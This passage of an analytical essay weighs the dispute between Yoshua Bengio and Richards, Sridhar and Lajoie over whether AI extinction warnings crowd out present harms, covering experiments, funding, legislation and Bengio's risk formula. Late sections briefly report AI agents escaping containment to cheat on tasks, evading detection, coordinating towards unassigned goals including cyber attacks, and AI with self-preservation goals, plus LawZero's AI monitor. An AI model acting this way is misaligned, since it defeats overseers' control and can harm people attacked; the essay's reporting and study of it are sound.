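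The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

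One result did give some support to the claim that attention to extinction crowds out present harms. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the effect did not reappear in the larger third study, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

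This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate every risk highly but newspapers have limited space to cover them. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023) found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Support for policies may follow a different pattern. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review mixed evidence, including an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policy.

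Hoes and Gilardi also didn't study legislators choosing between bills or foundations choosing between grants, and reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news about doom. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

### Money and policy in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims that extinction distracts from present harms are "largely unsupported". They rely heavily on evidence that Grunewald gathered in December 2023, about six months after the extinction statement. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to those who worry about extinction.

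Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics organisations had mostly held steady or grown. In a simple statistical model, interest in extinction had little measurable effect on searches for most present harms or the people who campaign about them. Copyright was an exception. Searches for it rose over the period, but Grunewald estimated that they would have risen slightly more without the interest in extinction. Funders also continued to support work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

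The evidence from policy was more mixed. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, but at the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but noted that the organisers had deliberately left other harms to existing national and international processes.

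This evidence covers only a few months, and foundations often decide on grants long before they announce them. It counts against an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms, but is only weak evidence against a slow decline. Swoboda and colleagues also attack a broader argument than the one in Noema, which includes the claims that talk of extinction attracts investment and helps technology executives dominate policy. They show that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, but Richards and colleagues need only the claim that attention is finite. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs here. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless.

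The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to argue that attention to extinction distracts from present harms, but he has since said he was wrong, in remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He thinks this distraction has not happened either in public opinion or among the coalitions that lobby on policy. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order on AI, despite being unwilling to work together.

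### Laws in 2025 and 2026

California is a useful test because its legislators have passed bills on both kinds of risk. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The next month he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire workers.

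Newsom said he vetoed SB 7, the bill on workers, because it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. That objection has nothing to do with extinction, although someone could cite the veto as evidence of crowding out because the bill on catastrophic risk survived.

Colorado is a closer match for Richards's mortgage example. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets loans, jobs or housing. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, after businesses complained about the cost of complying.

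Donald Trump ended protections against both kinds of risk in January 2025 when he revoked Biden's order, which included measures on bias and reporting rules for the most powerful models. That May he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. Members of Congress have also proposed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, but none has passed.

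The clearest obstacle to laws on present harms has been opposition to regulation, which also holds back laws on extinction. This evidence is incomplete because nobody can count the bills legislators would have written if they had never heard of extinction. But if Richards were right that extinction always displaces something more urgent, it would be surprising that Congress acted on deepfakes before extinction.

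The worry about poorly suited rules holds up better. SB 53 does nothing for someone refused a mortgage because of a biased model, though it increases transparency, which Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie feared such rules would reduce. The conflict over open models is also real. Bengio points out that developers cannot fix a model once they have released it to everyone. He would prefer to give trusted researchers controlled access, which would help with some research but would not help a small company that wanted to build a rival product.

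### Whether the effect runs only one way

Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention away from present harms. He replies that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of exploited children. This is a good answer to calls for silence, but Richards and colleagues object to making extinction one of society's highest priorities. His reply is weaker against that objection because a parliament can pass only so many laws a year, however many problems the country discusses.

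Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie also claim an asymmetry. They write that prioritizing extinction may impair work on known risks, but "The converse is not true." Limited attention alone doesn't justify this claim. If a politician can attend to only three issues, a warning about mortgages can push out a warning about extinction just as easily as the reverse.

Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie could defend the asymmetry in two ways. They could argue that extinction is more memorable, as Richards told Coutu. Hoes and Gilardi's study gives this little support, since participants still thought present harms more likely after reading about extinction. They could also argue that remedies for present harms reduce the larger risk too. Tools against today's scammers might help against a manipulative superintelligence, whereas a plan for a superintelligence may do nothing about today's scams. But they also say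 that some research on extinction, such as work on detecting manipulation, would bring immediate benefits.

Some people who worry about extinction argue the opposite, that attention to present harms can crowd out efforts to prevent extinction. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that halting AI development would also ease many present harms, whereas concentrating on one present harm may draw money and talent away from preventing extinction. The post itself says that AI ethics campaigns have made many American politicians hostile to the word "safety", and so less willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

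The same commenter notes that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only whether attention to extinction reduces concern about present harms. Their experiments could help test the reverse, because one group read only about immediate harms, and researchers could check whether those people became less worried about extinction.

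## How the authors and Bengio disagree inside the same institute

Bengio agrees with Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie that nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio thinks people should estimate it anyway, one step at a time, and take precautions while they are unsure. Richards thinks such estimates contain almost no information, and he wants better evidence before governments reorder their priorities.

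### Bengio's formula

In 2023, Bengio broke the risk into four statements in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Each assumes that society makes no relevant change to its regulations.

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI (one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks) at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
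- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** Even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

If PA, PB, PC and PD are the probabilities of these statements, the risk of catastrophe is roughly

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

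The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A is true. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

To illustrate with invented numbers, a worried expert might answer 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. A calmer expert might answer 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.99, which gives 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01, or 0.055%.

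The first result is about 136 times the second, mostly because of D. Defences that work 80% of the time fail 20 times as often as defences that work 99% of the time. If the calmer expert raised PA to 0.9 because AI has improved so quickly since 2023, the result would still be only about 0.5%, so faster progress doesn't settle the argument. The authors' checkpoints are in effect a reason to think that PD is close to 1, and they and Bengio differ most on PD.

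Bengio proposed polling experts, multiplying each expert's answers together and averaging the products. For the two imaginary experts the average is 3.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the worried one. (Averaging their answers first and then multiplying would give 2.0%.) So the result of a real poll would depend heavily on how many very worried people took part.

The formula also covers more than the essay does. Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as a catastrophe, even if most people survive. In statement B, a human gives the catastrophic order, which is the switch from rogue AI to misuse that Sridhar complained about. If only statement C counts, the two illustrations give 5% and 0.01%.

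Bengio doesn't much like the term "existential risk" either. In autumn 2023, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that "loss of control" was better, because people could lose control of an AI and suffer badly without dying out (*Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Obsolete). He called extinction a "hopefully, unlikely event".

### The dinosaur's colour

Richards objects to estimating the risk at all. In September 2023 he said that people worried about extinction tend to make up numbers, calculate with them and then trust the result because it came from a calculation. He calls this "science theater". He compares it to polling palaeontologists about a dinosaur's colour, and thinks the honest answer in both cases is that nobody knows. Sridhar also doubted that adding up researchers' guesses produces reliable data, and worried that people would apply the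 results too widely.

Bengio's own forecasts give Richards some support. In the FAQ, he put superhuman AI 5 to 20 years away with 95% confidence. That August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave the same range for human-level AI with 90% confidence. The difference is small, but it suggests neither percentage came from a calculation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied probabilities in a similar way, afterwards wanted to add a percentage point or two for scenarios his premises had missed, and called this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

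Bengio later accepted part of the objection. He wrote in 2024 that expert polls were not enough on their own to drive policy, and that he trusted them "to some extent", much as he trusts economists' combined long-term predictions. He thinks experts' intuitions draw on a good deal of knowledge that they can't easily put into a model. But economists can check their old forecasts against what happened, while people predicting extinction by AI have no past cases to learn from.

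One weakness of the dinosaur comparison is that nothing urgent depends on the dinosaur's colour. A palaeontologist can leave the question open for fifty years, but a government has to decide how much to spend on AI safety this year, and spending nothing is also a decision. In the FAQ, Bengio distinguishes unlikely scenarios from plausible ones whose details are uncertain, and says the right response to the second kind is to work on the details.

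Even if every number in his formula is a guess, it can help two people who disagree about extinction find out whether they disagree about the machines, the people using them or the defences. It is much less useful for producing a percentage to show a minister.

### Who has to prove what

Bengio wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. His main reason is that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. He says those who dismiss the danger can't offer a satisfactory way to control even current systems. Richards and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who want to change society's priorities. They think opinions about the risk vary too much to justify moving funding, research and regulation away from issues such as AI's effects on workers.

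These two standards are compatible, because the evidence could be too weak either to rule extinction out or to rank it with nuclear war. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar hold roughly that position. Bengio's 2024 post mostly addresses people who think there is no need to worry, so much of it does not apply to Richards and his coauthors.

Bengio describes an older version of this disagreement, between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Bengio concludes that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but that decision-makers should take precautions before they are certain. The chain reaction did work, which makes Szilard look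 wise, but one case chosen after the outcome was known can't show that precaution is usually right.

Richards prefers to compare AI with climate change. He thinks AI researchers are roughly where climate scientists were in the 1970s, when the data were not yet clear. He said he would switch to making AI safety a priority if the evidence became more like the evidence on climate change around 2000. He accepted that earlier limits on emissions would have made today's transition easier. But he thinks limits that came too early would have denied the world many of the benefits of industry, and that the same is true of AI. Sridhar added that people know that cutting emissions would stop climate change, but researchers disagree about whether pausing AI development would make anyone safer.

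Sridhar's point is good, because strong evidence of a danger doesn't help a government much if it doesn't know how to reduce that danger. Richards's comparison is less convincing about timing. Climate scientists had about thirty years, from the 1970s to 2000, to improve their data. Bengio expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years of 2023, and he points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades. If he is right, waiting as long as people did on climate would mean acting only after human-level AI had arrived.

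Richards also didn't specify what evidence about AI would be equivalent to the climate science of 2000. There is certainly more evidence now than when he said this. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyber attacks. These incidents make statement C much easier to believe, but they provide less evidence about D because humanity survived them.

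### What each side wants done

Bengio's formula helps explain why he cares so much about access to powerful models. He says that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor, because one person with access is enough to cause B or C. If everyone with access has the same small, independent chance of causing B or C, the worried expert's estimates put the chance that nobody does at 0.25. With a thousandth as many people, that chance rises to 0.25 to the power of 1/1,000, or about 0.9986, and the total risk falls from 7.5% to about 0.014%.

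Much here depends on the assumption that everyone is equally dangerous. Limits on access would leave the most powerful systems with their developers, who also run the most ambitious experiments on them. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion belonged to OpenAI, which would be among the last to lose access under almost any scheme. Such limits are therefore a better defence against criminals than against accidents at leading labs.

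Bengio would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and he would speed up specialised AI for socially useful purposes. Ideally, he would put the most powerful systems in the hands of neutral international organisations, which he describes as a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Committees rather than individuals would decide what to ask a new system in its first tests.

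Under the regulation Bengio described to Obsolete, governments would register large models and could withdraw the registration of unsafe ones. Countries that agreed on minimum standards would trade freely with each other and put up barriers against AI products from the rest. He also thought publicly funded labs might be safer than companies, because they would have less reason to sacrifice safety for profit. He compared regulation to an insurance policy against things people don't understand well enough.

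Richards and colleagues mention tight government control, like that over nuclear weapons research, as an outcome they expect most AI researchers to reject. This is the widest policy gap between the two sides. The authors do want regulation that prevents inappropriate uses of AI and makes its development more transparent.

Bengio shares some of the worry about state power. He says in the FAQ that people must work hard to avoid a "Big Brother" society in which governments watch every keyboard in the name of preventing extinction. He also expects authoritarian governments to handle AI badly, because nobody can correct their mistakes. He proposes democratic oversight of whoever controls the systems, including international bodies, and admits this would be hard to arrange. The authors' concern about concentrated power applies to public monopolies as well as private ones.

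The two sides were closer on open release in 2024 than their general positions suggest. The authors fear that limits on publishing models would obstruct transparency and protect monopolies. Bengio thought that publishing current models might still do more good than harm, because it helped academic safety research and the models were apparently not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He wanted elected governments rather than chief executives to decide when that changed. He said it pained him to ask whether freely shared knowledge is always good, and he compared future models to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

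Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter. University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024) describes the letter as a call for a complete halt to research, which overstates it. He has since argued that delaying a cure for cancer a little may be worth it if the delay makes AI controllable. This reasonably answers the authors' argument that anyone who believed in the risk would want to stop all AI research, since someone can want to slow only the most dangerous projects. Sridhar's doubt about whether a pause would help still applies to his position.

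The two sides also want some of the same things. In 2023, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar suggested that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms jointly ask politicians for three things: audits of AI systems, AI whose reasoning people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Sridhar thought the ban was a particularly good place to start, because people understand the danger and know what to do about it. Bengio has called for audits, and he supported a ban on such weapons before he began worrying about extinction. He also wants tools that can detect an AI's hidden goals, which is close to the demand for interpretable systems.

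Both sides want to protect human rights, and both cite the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, which grew out of discussions that Bengio started with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities. Both also worry about manipulation, though Bengio goes further and would punish counterfeiting human identities as severely as counterfeiting money.

The shared demands would not settle the disagreement. Checking a mortgage model for bias requires different tests from checking whether an agent can escape its computer, and somebody would have to decide which audits to fund first.

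### How colleagues at Mila reacted

Some people at Mila worried about extinction from AI before Bengio did. Bengio told Obsolete that he had supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very interested in the subject and stayed at Mila for a doctorate under another supervisor. Bengio didn't pay much attention at the time. Like many people in machine learning, he thought the danger was remote and the benefits would come first.

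Bengio told Susan D'Agostino in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (October 2023) that when he changed his mind that year, the most frequent reaction at Mila came from people who worried mainly about discrimination and human rights. They feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would take attention away from present injustices, such as the concentration of power and the lack of a voice for minorities and people in other countries. That is very close to one of the essay's main arguments. But Bengio named nobody and was summarizing what others had told him, so his account doesn't show how many people at Mila agreed with the authors.

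Bengio doesn't mention the essay in his August 2023 post, which came out the month after it. He asks how "generally rational colleagues that share humanist values" can disagree so strongly about AI. Part of his answer is that researchers find it painful to think that their life's work might do great harm, so they look for reassuring arguments, as he says he did himself. He also warns that people on both sides, including him, may be biased, and criticises both those who are certain of doom and those who ridicule the danger as science fiction.

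Researchers' motives don't show who is right, because someone with a career in AI has a motive to dismiss the danger, and anyone who has publicly warned of catastrophe has one to keep believing in it.

Neither side always followed Bengio's advice about humility. He told Obsolete, speaking of critics in general, that calling the risk merely speculative was "dishonest" and that the claim about distraction was "not an honest argument". The essay's authors accept that most people raising the alarm are sincere, but add that they "simply have not considered the unintended consequences". Bengio had considered them by then, since his FAQ includes a question about them. None of this is evidence of a personal quarrel. In 2024 he told Maclean's that unproductive debates with colleagues were the hardest part for him psychologically, but he didn't say he meant colleagues at Mila.

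### What they have done since 2023

Bengio had asked for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments. In November 2023 the British government commissioned him to lead something similar, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. By mid-2024 it involved 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and more than 70 experts. Richards's objection applies less to such a report than to a poll, because a report can set out the evidence and the disagreements without averaging anyone's guesses.

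In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build an honest AI to act as a safeguard on other systems. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million, while The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* gives $30 million. The AI would be "non-agentic", meaning it would answer questions and make judgements without pursuing goals in the world. In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for using such an AI to monitor other models and block dangerous actions, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

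Bengio had identified a problem with this idea in his FAQ. Someone can turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then does it. So even if LawZero succeeds technically, governments would still have to stop people from using its methods unsafely. The project is nonetheless close to the research on detecting manipulation that Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie approve of, and a working monitor would be useful against today's models.

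Bengio's public warnings have become sharper. In 2023 he told Obsolete that it was lucky that the leaders of many frontier labs were aware of the risks. In October 2025 he warned that companies' race for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In September 2026 he said, "We're losing control" (AFP, 2026). On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he asked the researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, to leave those companies if safety was their priority. He also admitted that motivated reasoning had once kept him at his own research. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

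Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay, has changed roles at Google. His current biography in Noema lists him as chief technology officer of Technology & Society, founder of a team called Paradigms of Intelligence, and author of the book *What Is Intelligence?* A search found no public statements on extinction by him, Richards, Lajoie or Sridhar from 2024 to 2026, so it is unknown whether any of them thinks the evidence has advanced since the 1970s.
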